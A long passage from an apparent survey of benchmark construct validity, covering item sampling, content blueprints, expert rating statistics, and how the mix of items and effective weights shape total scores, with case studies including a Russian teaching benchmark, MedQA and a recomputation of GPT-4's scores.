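Developers who have defined what a benchmark should measure can use that definition to choose its items. Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways to choose items. In convenience sampling, developers take whatever material is easy to get. In criterion sampling, they filter a larger collection by stated rules. Targeted and random sampling both start from a defined range of tasks, and developers pick items from it deliberately in targeted sampling and by chance in random sampling.

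| Method | Used at least in part | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The results section reports that 12.3 per cent of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another" 27.0 per cent used it in part, but the recommendations give 27.0 per cent as the total. Only 7.0 per cent of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, which matters for the error bars discussed earlier because the usual standard error assumes it. The reviewers agreed on the sampling method even less often than on most other questions, so the differences between the methods are only approximate.

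In the raw counts, the reviewers judged that 253 benchmarks were meant to cover only part of what their definitions included and that 196 were meant to cover all of it.

Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured its target. The reviewers accepted even weak evidence, such as a paper's suggestion that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers compared their results with those of similar benchmarks (35.2 per cent) or included a human baseline (32.4 per cent).

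The reviewers rarely found claims that went beyond a paper's own definition, and this was one of the questions they agreed on most. Perhaps going from "solves these word problems" to "can reason" is more common in headlines and product announcements than in the papers that introduce benchmarks. But vague definitions are also hard to exceed, because if a paper never says what reasoning excludes, almost any claim about reasoning fits its definition.

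The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist venues, such as medical journals. It also stops at 2024, and most papers had only one main reviewer. Later surveys, such as Branford and Kraft, have tended to cite it instead of repeating the count. *EvalSafetyGap*, which covers 373 studies published up to 2026, cites the review's finding that only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

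### What is missing inside a benchmark

Two earlier studies looked at a few benchmarks in much more detail. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from educational testing in which developers treat every design choice as part of an argument about what the scores mean. For each choice, developers should describe what they did, justify it and support the justification with evidence. Liu and colleagues turned this into a worksheet of 20 questions and applied it to three benchmarks. BoolQ (2019) consists of yes-or-no questions from real users. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight existing datasets into a test of language understanding. HELM, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, began with fifteen existing datasets.

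The developers described many of their choices but justified few of them, and they rarely gathered evidence that the choices worked. SuperGLUE, for example, includes a test of causal reasoning but neither defines causal reasoning nor explains how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM does better at first by stating that it aims to measure practical usefulness and connecting this to seven qualities, including accuracy. But it then describes accuracy as an umbrella term for the usual accuracy-like metrics. This defines accuracy by the metrics used to measure it, which leaves no way to check whether they measure it well.

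HELM also reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ's creators had not designed their questions to reveal bias, and Liu and colleagues found no argument that the questions could. One of HELM's bias metrics counts words associated with different demographic groups in a model's answers and compares the counts with an equal split. HELM's developers described the word lists but did not explain why an equal split was the right standard. For example, an answer about the history of Japan would fail that standard without being biased in any ordinary sense.

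Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not their websites or code. They covered just three benchmarks, all several years old, which cannot represent the whole field. The study is more useful for showing where gaps in the reasoning occur than for estimating how common they are.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined individual items in four test sets for stereotyping. These sets mostly present a language system with two contrasting sentences and record how it treats each. The paper's title comes from an item in one of them, StereoSet. After the sentence "I really like Norwegian salmon" (with "Norwegian" misspelled), the system has to choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars on the football team. The item is labeled as a test of a stereotype about race.

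Blodgett and colleagues checked whether each test set clearly defined stereotyping, rather than applying their own definition. They then drew up a list of faults and labelled random samples of 100 items, or all 120 items in the smallest set. The share of labelled items free of these faults was 6 per cent in one part of StereoSet and 0 per cent in the other, 3 per cent in CrowS-Pairs, 38 and 22 per cent in the two parts of WinoBias, and 58 per cent in Winogender.

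A single spelling mistake disqualifies an item in this count, but careless editing explains little of the result. Forgiving spelling, grammar and similar basic faults raises the figures for StereoSet only to 10 and 9 per cent, and the figure for CrowS-Pairs to 7 per cent. Most of the remaining faults concern what a stereotype is. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one. A StereoSet item contrasts a caring mother with a mean one, but the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and the item cannot test for that because it never mentions fathers.

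Crowd workers wrote the items for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Wallach and colleagues point out that without an explicit definition, these workers had to decide for themselves what counts as a stereotype, for example whether a true generalisation about a group does. WinoBias and Winogender have a much narrower target, gender stereotypes about occupations, and both did better. The narrower definition probably helped, but researchers wrote those items themselves, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the definition. Blodgett and colleagues also found little analysis of which stereotypes any of the four sets included.

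### Safety benchmarks in 2026

The background concepts in safety are especially broad. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34 per cent) explicitly specified which risks they covered.

Yu and colleagues' figure is far below the 78.2 per cent that Bean and colleagues reported, but Yu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, so the gap does not show that practice has become worse. For example, a paper can define toxicity in a sentence without saying which kinds it leaves out.

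Safety engineers usually define risk by how likely and how severe a harm is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, which counts a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The developers who used pass rates in effect defined safety as the absence of failures, regardless of severity, though few may have meant to.

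Developers of safety benchmarks also have to decide what to do when annotators disagree about an item. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how these developers work, found that 94 per cent of 210 safety benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Many developers dropped items that fell below a minimum level of agreement. This makes the labels more reliable but changes the construct. A harmlessness benchmark without borderline cases measures only how a model handles clear ones, although much of the public argument about harmlessness is about borderline cases.

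Unclear definitions also make benchmarks hard to compare. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and had to group the benchmarks' targets under their own labels because developers' descriptions were often vague or inconsistent. For example, they put both "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". Safety benchmarks with the same label still often ranked models differently.

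*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for written definitions, called a concept specification, which consists of patterns with slots to fill. For demeaning text, one pattern might be "compares a group of people to an animal", with slots for the group and the animal. An AI system can help draft the specification, and the format comes with a worksheet for checking it. A developer could give the finished specification to annotators or to a language model that scores answers, so that they no longer have to supply their own definition.

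## Planning and checking which aspects the items cover

A definition specifies which tasks belong to a construct, but someone must still turn it into a set of items. Developers of educational tests do much of this work by deciding how many items each aspect will get before they write any. Other people can check coverage afterwards by asking experts to rate the items or by comparing the finished benchmark with an outside description of its subject.

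### From a claim to a task

Mislevy and colleagues set out evidence-centred design, a method of planning tests, in 2003. Developers begin with the claim they want to make about a test taker, work out what behaviour would support it, and write tasks that give the test taker a chance to show that behaviour. Suppose the claim is that a model can advise teachers on classroom discipline. Supporting behaviour would include predicting how pupils will react to something a teacher says, so a suitable task would describe an incident in class and ask what is likely to happen next. Developers who start instead with whatever questions they can get may find that none supports the claim they had in mind.

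Liu and colleagues, who adapted the method to benchmarks, explain its five parts. Developers list the attributes they want to measure and connect them with the intended use of the scores (the student model). They describe the pool of tasks (the task model) and set the instructions and layout so that these do not affect the scores (the presentation model). They choose tasks from the pool and judge whether these will provide enough evidence about every attribute (the assembly model). Finally, they set the rules for scoring each response and combining the scores (the evidence model).

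Even if the item pool is good, coverage can suffer when developers assemble the benchmark from it. The developers of HELM, the large comparison of LLMs described earlier, use at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and Liu and colleagues found no description of how the developers choose these items. A random selection would roughly keep the proportions of the original dataset, but taking the first 1,000 items might not, for example if the dataset is sorted by topic.

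The main product of this planning is a *blueprint*. In its simplest form it is a table with a row for each aspect and a column for each level of thinking, and the number in each cell tells the writers how many items to produce. If a test has $N$ items, $w_a$ is the share of aspect $a$ and $v_l$ is the share of level $l$, the number for a cell is

$$n_{al} = N\,w_a\,v_l$$

provided that every aspect has the same mix of levels. In a test of 1,000 items with 20 per cent geometry and 30 per cent application, for example, the writers would have to produce 60 geometry items at the application level. The shares $w_a$ are the ones that the definition has to supply. A blueprint therefore forces developers to choose them openly, and anyone who reads it can spot an empty cell before the writing starts.

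### A teaching benchmark, step by step

Kardanova and colleagues began planning their teaching benchmark with the Russian professional standard for teachers, which employers use when they hire and manage staff. They selected nine responsibilities in the standard that a teacher could hand to an assistant, such as suggesting teaching methods, grading homework and helping with records. They then condensed these into six outcomes. Two of them, designing individual learning programmes and preparing assignments, concern work with students. The other four concern advice to the teacher and include finding lesson materials, reviewing students' work and analysing data on attendance and motivation.

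Experts then used textbooks and university syllabuses to divide the field into 16 content areas, and divided each area into smaller units. The area covering traditional approaches to teaching, for example, had eight units, including theoretical foundations and methods of assessment.

The team took three levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of educational goals. *Reproduction* means recalling facts and definitions, *understanding* means explaining or interpreting them, and *application* means using them in a new situation. One understanding item describes a noisy class in which the teacher praises one boy and tells the other children they are behaving incorrectly. The correct answer is that his classmates will think worse of him and he may start breaking the rules. An application item asks how a young teacher should speak to first-graders from migrant families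 who know little Russian.

The team recruited 34 item writers, including university professors, school principals and teachers. Fourteen of the writers had doctorates. The team planned for two experts to write about 250 items for each area. All the writers received training in writing multiple-choice questions. The instructions recommended basing wrong options on typical mistakes from the writers' own work, and avoiding hints that would help a machine but not a person.

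Each item then went through three rounds of review. Supervisors for each subject checked seven points, including whether the item tested the content unit and level on its label and whether the answer was definitely correct. Specialists in test development then checked how well the writers had constructed the question, and the project's managers checked the rules specific to LLMs. Writers had to revise any item that failed. The result was 3,936 original items, distributed as follows (the table shows five of the 16 areas):

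| Content area | Reproduction | Understanding | Application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom management | 93 | 77 | 84 | 254 |
| Students with disabilities | 39 | 184 | 31 | 254 |
| Extracurricular education | 24 | 129 | 88 | 241 |
| Teaching computer science | 56 | 26 | 156 | 238 |
| Project-based learning | 78 | 71 | 78 | 227 |
| All 16 areas | 713 | 1,891 | 1,332 | 3,936 |

This is far more than most benchmark developers do. Readers can trace an item back to a content unit and compare the list of areas with the professional standard. These checks also reveal some weak points.

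The most important choice is how to weight the areas. Every area has between 227 and 259 items, or about a sixteenth of the total, and the paper gives no reason for treating the areas as equal. With equal weights, the number of items on a subject depends on where the experts drew the boundaries between areas. Teaching mathematics and teaching computer science are separate areas, so together they have 478 items, or 12 per cent of the benchmark. If the experts had combined them into one area, the same plan would have given them about half as many. The developers could instead have asked teachers how often they would want help with each area, or how much harm bad advice would do. These two questions would probably lead to different weights, and choosing between them is part of defining what a competent assistant is.

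The items, by contrast, are spread very unevenly across the levels. Application makes up 66 per cent of the items on teaching computer science but only 12 per cent of those on students with disabilities. There may be good reasons for this, but the paper does not say how many items were planned for each cell, so readers cannot tell which differences the team intended.

Kardanova and colleagues seem to claim too much when they say that following the professional standard "gives confidence" that the benchmark includes all significant elements of the field. None of the 16 areas is obviously about keeping records or analysing attendance, although both tasks were on the team's lists. Most of the six outcomes also involve producing something, such as a learning programme or a report, but every item is multiple-choice. A model that recognises good advice about lesson planning may still write poor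 lesson plans. The team acknowledges that multiple-choice questions may miss more complex kinds of thinking and suggests adding open-ended tasks.

The main text and the appendix also name the last area differently. In the main text it is teaching methods that promote functional literacy (using school knowledge in everyday life), but in the appendix it is methods of teaching "other subjects". Both names may refer to the same 249 items, but they suggest different content.

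The team also departed from one of its own principles. It warned developers not to fit the content to a model's training data or deliberately write tasks that models cannot answer, because the items would then stop reflecting what matters in human work. Yet its instructions told writers to avoid popular sources and authors, and the developers left out overly simple factual questions because models already answer those well. The reproduction items therefore underrepresent basic facts. Kardanova and colleagues give this as one possible reason why GPT-4 did worse on the reproduction items than on the understanding items.

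### Two plans from 2026

Developers can also plan coverage for open-ended tasks. *L2-Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for designing second-language lessons and divides this construct into 12 competencies and 31 sub-competencies. The benchmark has more than 1,000 tasks, each with a reference answer, and a language model scores the responses using a rubric. These tasks are closer to what a teacher would ask for than multiple-choice questions are, but the scores depend on another model's judgement. The developers state that the benchmark does not measure whether lessons designed with a model's help improve learning, and that it currently covers only British and American English.

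Even when a benchmark is carefully planned, the proportions of its finished items can differ from the plan. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) is based on the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools use and which have 12 areas each for middle school and high school. The team planned 100 items per area, divided almost equally between recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning, a balance they chose "without any prior hypothesis". One language model wrote the items, and programs removed near-duplicates and items that were too hard to read. Three other models then judged whether each item was accurate and matched its standard.

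The middle-school plan included 408 recall items, but the finished set has 329. The other two levels lost only about 20 items each, so recall went from slightly the largest level to clearly the smallest. Perhaps more recall items failed the duplicate check because short factual questions on one topic soon start to resemble each other.

The team removed every item on which the three model judges disagreed. A team member who had taught science for ten years then reviewed 240 of the remaining items, spread evenly over the areas, and found that they did not align perfectly with the standards. This was only one person's opinion, but she found problems in items that all three models had accepted, so agreement between models is not enough to show that an item belongs in its cell.

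### Borrowing a blueprint from a school test

Because planning takes time and expertise, Fang and colleagues propose basing benchmarks on existing tests where possible. In their procedure, PATCH, developers define the construct and then look for a test of it that psychometricians have validated on a representative sample of people. If no suitable test exists, they have to develop one. They turn the test's items into prompts, collect the LLMs' responses and grade them by the test's official rules. They then use a statistical model of how people answered the same items to place LLMs and people on one scale.

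A suitable test needs a clearly described population of human test takers, released items, and available human answers or item statistics calculated from them. Few tests qualify, because many organisations keep their items secret for commercial reasons or to reuse them. Among tests of academic proficiency, Fang and colleagues knew of only two they could use, both international school tests, and only from certain years.

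They demonstrated the method with the eighth-grade mathematics test from the 2011 Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS). Pupils in 56 countries and regions took part, typically about 4,000 from 150 schools in each. The 88 released items cover number, algebra, geometry, and data and chance, which experts from the participating countries had agreed were representative of the curriculum. In each area, the items require pupils to know facts, apply them or reason with them. The set is about a hundredth the size of GSM8K, yet it includes the geometry and data that Fang and colleagues found missing from GSM8K.

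A blueprint taken from an existing test is useful only if the borrowed items still follow it. TIMSS publishes only some of its items, so developers have to check that these keep the proportions of the full test. More than a third of the 88 items contain pictures or diagrams, so Fang and colleagues tested two models that can process images. A developer testing a text-only model would have to drop those items, which would probably remove many of the geometry and data questions.

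The items could also have been in the models' training data. Fang and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the two models did not recognise the items' identification codes. That is weak evidence, since a model could have learned a question without its code. They then released the items in a format that LLMs can read, so later models are more likely to have been trained on them.

Fang and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a blueprint made for people suits LLMs, because proficiency may not mean the same thing for both. Their method works best for claims that compare a model with people, for example that it does eighth-grade mathematics better than the average pupil in South Korea. The method doesn't help with constructs that nobody tests in people, such as refusing to give instructions for making a weapon.

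### Asking experts about each item

Whether or not the developers had a blueprint, experts can check the items afterwards. A common statistic for this is the *content validity ratio*, which Lawshe introduced in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential for measuring the construct. If $N$ is the number of experts and $n$ is the number who call the item essential, the ratio is

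$$CVR = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The content validity ratio is −1 if no expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and 1 if all do. If eight out of ten experts call it essential, the ratio is $(8-5)/5 = 0.6$.

Whether 0.6 is high enough depends on the size of the panel, because a small panel can agree by chance. If ten people voted by tossing coins, an item would get at least eight votes 5.5 per cent of the time and at least nine votes 1.1 per cent of the time, so eight votes just miss the usual 5 per cent standard. Lawshe published a table of minimum values, which other researchers have since recalculated. *Discovering the critical number of respondents to validate an item* (2024) cites a 2012 recalculation and proposes a cut-off based on the binomial distribution, which gives the probabilities above.

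*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the ratio to compare items written by people with items written by GPT-4. Each item described a situation and four possible reactions, and was meant to reveal how self-conscious a person is. Seven doctoral students in psychology rated the items. The researchers required a ratio of at least 0.71, or six votes out of seven.

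The 21 human-written items were translations from a German test, and their ratios averaged only 0.22. In one item, a guest at a birthday party suggests that the respondent give a short speech. All seven raters judged this item unsuitable overall. Openly declining such a request has serious social consequences in China, so the answers might reflect manners more than self-consciousness. The same item can therefore suit a construct in one country but not in another.

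GPT-4's items averaged 0.14 when the prompt contained only basic instructions and examples. They averaged 0.67 when the researchers added a precise definition of the trait along with other guidance, and 0.76 after further changes to the prompt. This fits the idea that both people and models need a definition to write items. But the researchers changed several things at once and had only seven items per prompt, so they cannot say how much the definition contributed.

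Expert panels can disagree, and their members may have limited expertise. In Li and colleagues' study, the raters' agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this moderate. Milano and colleagues, who used the ratio to test an automated method of checking items, relied on ten graduate students in psychology. That is reasonable for a personality questionnaire, but a surgical benchmark would need practicing surgeons as raters.

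A more basic problem is that experts rate only the items they are given, so their ratings can show whether those items belong to the construct but not whether an aspect of it has no items. Researchers often average the ratios of all the items and call the result the content validity index of the whole test. If a benchmark for school mathematics consists of 50 algebra items and every expert considers every item essential, the index is 1, the highest possible value, even though the benchmark contains no geometry.

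Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, describe a 1982 study of the Beck Depression Inventory, a well-known questionnaire that doctors use to assess how severe a patient's depression is. In that study, Moran compared the questions with the nine criteria for depression in the American psychiatric manual of the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two only partly, and it had no questions on agitation. A panel could have called every question essential without noticing this gap. Moran found it by starting from the list of criteria and looking for questions that covered each one, which is also how a panel would have to use a blueprint.

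### Searching existing benchmarks for gaps

Somebody who wants to use an existing benchmark can also start from what they need and look for items that test it. Searching tens of thousands of items by hand is too slow. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the tool returns the items that seem to test it, usually within about five seconds.

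To start the search, a language model writes three sample questions for the user's task, because a short description such as "organic chemistry" looks nothing like a test item. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, then finds the stored items closest to these samples. Finally, a language model removes items that are clearly off topic.

To look for gaps in coverage, the researchers took 20 broad skills and had a language model write six variants of each, changing one feature at a time. A language model then judged which of the retrieved items were relevant to each variant. For writing a function, where the variants differed in programming language, the results were:

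| | Python | C++ | Rust | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of retrieved items judged relevant | 0.867 | 0.741 | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.286 | 0.100 |

A company whose programmers work in Go would learn little about a model from a general coding score that came mostly from Python. The order of the languages does not follow popularity either, since far more programmers use JavaScript or Java than Rust. Story requests varied less by genre, from 0.759 for fantasy to 0.517 for historical fiction, with mystery (0.654) and romance (0.625) in between.

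The 0.867 for Python is a share of the items that the search returned, not of all coding items. The search returns only the closest matches, so a language with 200 good items and one with 5,000 could both have a share close to 1. Low shares are more informative, because they mean that the search soon ran out of suitable items. The search might also have missed some, but a simple keyword search found the same pattern, so the embedding model is probably not the cause of the low shares.

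The tool also finds only gaps that somebody thinks to look for. If none of the variants had mentioned Go, the lack of Go items would have gone unnoticed. The list of variants serves the same purpose as the depression criteria in Moran's study, and a better definition of the skill would give a better list.

### When two sets on one topic disagree

Diddee and colleagues also used their tool to test whether different sets of items on the same topic rank models in the same order. For each of several topics, they compared the ranking of eight models on a specialised benchmark with the ranking on the items the tool retrieved. Rankings from small sets of items are unstable, so they used small random samples of the specialised benchmark as a baseline. On some topics, the two rankings agreed about as closely as the baseline. On others they disagreed much more, and sometimes one was nearly the reverse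 of the other.

After reading the items, the researchers named three causes:

- The sets may differ in format or scoring. On the Hindu religion, one benchmark asks which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The tool also returned an item from HellaSwag, in which the model has to continue a text about how to learn about ancient Hinduism. The best models on the first kind of item could be almost the worst on the second.
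- The sets may define the skill differently. One benchmark for solving puzzles asks about the order of coloured objects on a desk, whereas a retrieved item comes from a person who wants help with a first crossword.
- The sets may differ in whether they test a skill directly or in a realistic context. A programming benchmark asks for a function that compares numbers, and a retrieved item describes a candidate explaining an algorithm at a job interview.

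The causes are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. They could have changed the format of one set, for example, to see whether the rankings then matched. The reversals are also less surprising than they seem, because a model can probably continue a text about learning about Hinduism without knowing much about the religion. The two sets therefore cover the same topic but measure largely different constructs. A blueprint that lists only topics would miss this difference and put items from both sets in the same cell.

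The comparison of programming languages relied entirely on a language model's judgements of relevance. To check these judgements, Diddee and colleagues collected 4,260 from ten people who work on language technology. The rank correlation between the model's judgements and theirs was weak to moderate, ranging from 0.15 to 0.50 depending on the kind of query. For one group of queries, the model's average relevance score was also much higher than people's, at 0.88 compared with 0.58.

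Part of the weak correlation comes from how the researchers chose what to check. For three of the five kinds of query, people saw only the ten queries on which the model had rated the tool highest. Nearly all the results for those queries were relevant, which left little to rank. People also disagreed among themselves, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.29, mostly about whether an item was fully or only partly relevant. The shares given above count only fully relevant items, so the difference between mystery and romance means little. The drop from Python to Go is so large that the model's errors alone are unlikely to explain it, though nobody has checked those particular judgements by hand.

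### Comparing an exam with hospital records

Researchers can also compare medical benchmark items with records of actual medical work. Alaa and colleagues did this for MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. They had found that 60 per cent of the most cited studies of medical LLMs used public exam-based benchmarks, most often MedQA.

The researchers used doctors' notes from a large academic medical centre to represent medical practice. A program extracted medical concepts from the exam questions and the notes, using one standard vocabulary. The researchers also assigned each question and note to one of 15 kinds of clinical situation, such as making a diagnosis or managing a treatment. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its cases also contained far fewer concepts than real ones, because exam writers give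 only what a candidate needs to answer the question, while real notes include many irrelevant details.

Alaa and colleagues then tested whether MedQA scores predict how well a model handles real cases. They matched each question with ten patients whose notes contained the same drug or diagnosis. Llama 3 answered 54 per cent of the MedQA questions correctly and 48 per cent of the real cases. GPT-4 fell from 71 to 28 per cent, partly because it often gave no answer on real notes. Across the seven models they reported, the MedQA ranking and the real-case ranking were almost unrelated (rank correlation about −0.04, calculated from the published figures). Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, but the results give no reason to choose a model by its MedQA score.

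The real cases differed from MedQA in both content and format, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the poor prediction. Alaa and colleagues suggest that the simpler cases could explain it. Format could also matter, because the real cases came without answer options and the models did worse on MedQA itself when the researchers added more options.

Developers could use records like these to set the weights, which Kardanova and colleagues chose without explanation. If 30 per cent of a hospital's notes concern changes to a treatment, a developer could give that task 30 per cent of the items. But a rare emergency may deserve more items than its share of the notes, because a mistake could kill the patient. The notes also come from one hospital and contain only what its doctors wrote down. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own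 records and publish only the results. This would protect patients' privacy and help each hospital find a benchmark that resembles its own work.

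## How the mix of items shapes the total score

A blueprint sets how many items each aspect gets, and the scoring rule combines the answers into one number. Kardanova and colleagues claim that this total score reflects the aspects of a construct "in proportion to the presence of items loading on these constructs". This is true if "reflects" refers to how much each aspect adds to a model's total, but the number of items does not determine how much an aspect adds to the differences between models, which are what most leaderboard readers care about.

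When an evaluator tests several models, the results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call this table the response matrix. If every item earns the same credit, a model's total score is the average of its row, and sorting the items by aspect leaves that average unchanged:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Y_j = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\left(\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{j \in a} Y_j\right) = \sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

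$N$ is the number of items, $n_a$ is the number on aspect $a$, and $p_a$ is the model's accuracy on that aspect. The share $w_a = n_a/N$ is the aspect's *nominal weight*. This formula has the same form as the earlier one for the value that a benchmark should estimate, except that its shares come from the items that happen to be in the benchmark rather than from the definition of the construct.

HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 78 per cent of the reasoning questions and 58 per cent of the knowledge questions right, for a total of 68 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 78 and 50 per cent, for a total of 64 per cent. The two models tied on reasoning, so Claude's four-point lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions. The lead would have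 been two points if only a quarter of the questions had tested knowledge.

Because the weights are shares that add up to 1, the total always falls within the range of the model's lowest and highest aspect scores, and the mix of items determines where. A developer could give Claude Opus 5.5 any total from 58 to 78 by changing the proportions of the two kinds of question, as long as the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

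### When a different mix changes the order

For two models A and B, the difference between the totals is

$$T_A - T_B = \sum_a w_a\,d_a \qquad \text{with} \qquad d_a = p_{A,a} - p_{B,a}$$

The mix can reverse the order only if each model leads on some aspect, so that some $d_a$ are positive and others negative, as in the earlier comparison of arithmetic and geometry.

The mix of items can change which model ranks higher, even when each model's score on every aspect stays the same. Suppose model A scores 90 on one aspect and 50 on another, while model B scores 70 and 80. If the items are split evenly, B leads by 75 to 70. If the first aspect has 60 per cent of the items, they tie at 74. If it has 80 per cent, A leads by 82 to 72.

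The formula also shows that moving a share $\delta$ of the items from one aspect to another changes the gap by $\delta$ times the difference between the two values of $d_a$. A leads by 20 points on the first aspect and trails by 30 on the second, so moving 10 per cent of the items from one to the other shifts the gap by 5 points. Two models with similar profiles would need a much larger change to swap places, unless their totals were very close.

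### Items that depend on several attributes

So far each item has belonged to one aspect. Many items depend on several attributes at once, like the geometry problem in dense prose mentioned earlier. Extending the formula for loadings to any number of attributes $k$ gives

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\theta_{ik} + z_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_i = \sum_k \bar{\lambda}_k\,\theta_{ik} + \bar{z}_i$$

where $\bar{\lambda}_k$ is the average loading of all the items on attribute $k$. The total therefore depends on the sum of the loadings, whatever labels the items carry.

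A mathematics test might have 100 items, of which 80 load 0.5 on algebra and 20 load 0.5 on geometry. All the items are wordy, and each also loads 0.3 on reading. The loadings add up to 40 for algebra, 10 for geometry and 30 for reading. If models vary equally on the three attributes, reading affects the total score three times as much as geometry, although a blueprint would list no reading items. If the geometry items loaded 1.0 on geometry instead, geometry would affect the total half as much as algebra, with a quarter as many items.

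Kardanova and colleagues' own benchmark probably has a hidden attribute of this kind. Some of its multiple-choice items have several correct options, and a model gets no credit unless it picks exactly the right set. Scores on those items depend partly on judging how many options to choose, which isn't one of the 16 content areas.

The claim holds if "presence" means the combined strength of the loadings, but not if it means the number of items. The number of items is the more natural reading and the only one that a developer can check from a blueprint, because estimating the loadings requires answers from many models.

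### Effective weight

Even when each item measures only one aspect, an aspect with most of the items may have little to do with which model comes first. Measurement specialists distinguish the nominal weight from the *effective weight*, the share of the differences between totals that an aspect accounts for. Across a group of models, the variance of the total splits into one part for each aspect, and dividing each part by the whole gives

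$$e_a = \frac{w_a\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_a, T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = w_a\,r_a\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_T}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the models' accuracies on the aspect, $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of their totals, and $r_a$ is the correlation between those accuracies and the totals. The effective weights add up to 1. An aspect on which all models do about equally well has a small $\sigma_a$ and so a small effective weight, however many items it has. The effective weight can be negative if the models that do well on the aspect tend to have low totals.

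In this invented example, the first aspect has 80 per cent of the items:

| | First aspect | Second aspect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94 | 40 | 83.2 |
| Model 2 | 96 | 55 | 87.8 |
| Model 3 | 96 | 70 | 90.8 |
| Model 4 | 94 | 85 | 92.2 |

The first aspect supplies 76 points of the average total of 88.5, as the claim of proportionality predicts. But its effective weight is only 5 per cent, and the models rank in the same order as on the second aspect. The first aspect can separate two models' total scores by at most 1.6 points, the same effect as a difference of 8 points on the second aspect.

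Effective weights also depend on which models are in the comparison. Adding an older model that scores 50 and 30 raises the first aspect's effective weight from 5 to 82 per cent, because that aspect now separates the old model from the rest. Conversely, an aspect that once decided the ranking loses its influence when every new model gets nearly all of its items right, even though the benchmark's items have not changed.

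*CSWBench* (2026) tests how well models switch between languages in creative writing. In one of its two settings, the scores of twelve models on a dimension called licensing had a range of only 0.061, compared with 0.282 and 0.380 on two other dimensions. Removing licensing, or halving its weight, did not change the order of the models. Removing it also left the order unchanged in the other setting, where licensing scores had a range of 0.487, so the small range is probably not the only reason. The other dimensions may have ranked the models in much the same order.

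Components with equal weights can still differ in their influence on the total score. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories in several media, averages seven components equally but notes that they differ in range and influence. A common remedy is to first standardise each component by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This equalises the spreads, but the correlations $r_a$ can still differ, and adding a model changes the result.

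### Recomputing GPT-4's score on the teaching benchmark

Kardanova and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4, on their benchmark in 2024. The model is long out of date, but the results are a good test of the weighting formula because the paper gives the number of items in every part of the benchmark.

The paper reports that GPT-4 answered 39.2 per cent of all items correctly. It also reports scores for three levels of thinking: 43.9 per cent for reproduction, 48.2 for understanding and 41 for application. These figures can't all be right, because the overall score can't be lower than the score at every level. Weighting the level scores by the paper's item counts gives an overall score of 45.0 per cent.

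The correct level totals can be worked out from the rest of the paper. It gives GPT-4's accuracy at each level in each of the 16 content areas, and its appendix gives the number of items in each of the 48 cells. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct answers in each cell. For instance, 58.1 per cent of the 93 reproduction items on classroom management is 54. The 48 results add up to 1,541, which matches the total number of correct answers the paper reports, so the cell figures are almost certainly right and the paper's level totals wrong.

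| Level | Items | Correct | Accuracy recomputed | Accuracy in the paper | Average of the 16 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 713 | 297 | 41.7% | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| Understanding | 1,891 | 757 | 40.0% | 48.2% | 40.6% |
| Application | 1,332 | 487 | 36.6% | 41% | 35.1% |
| All | 3,936 | 1,541 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.1% |

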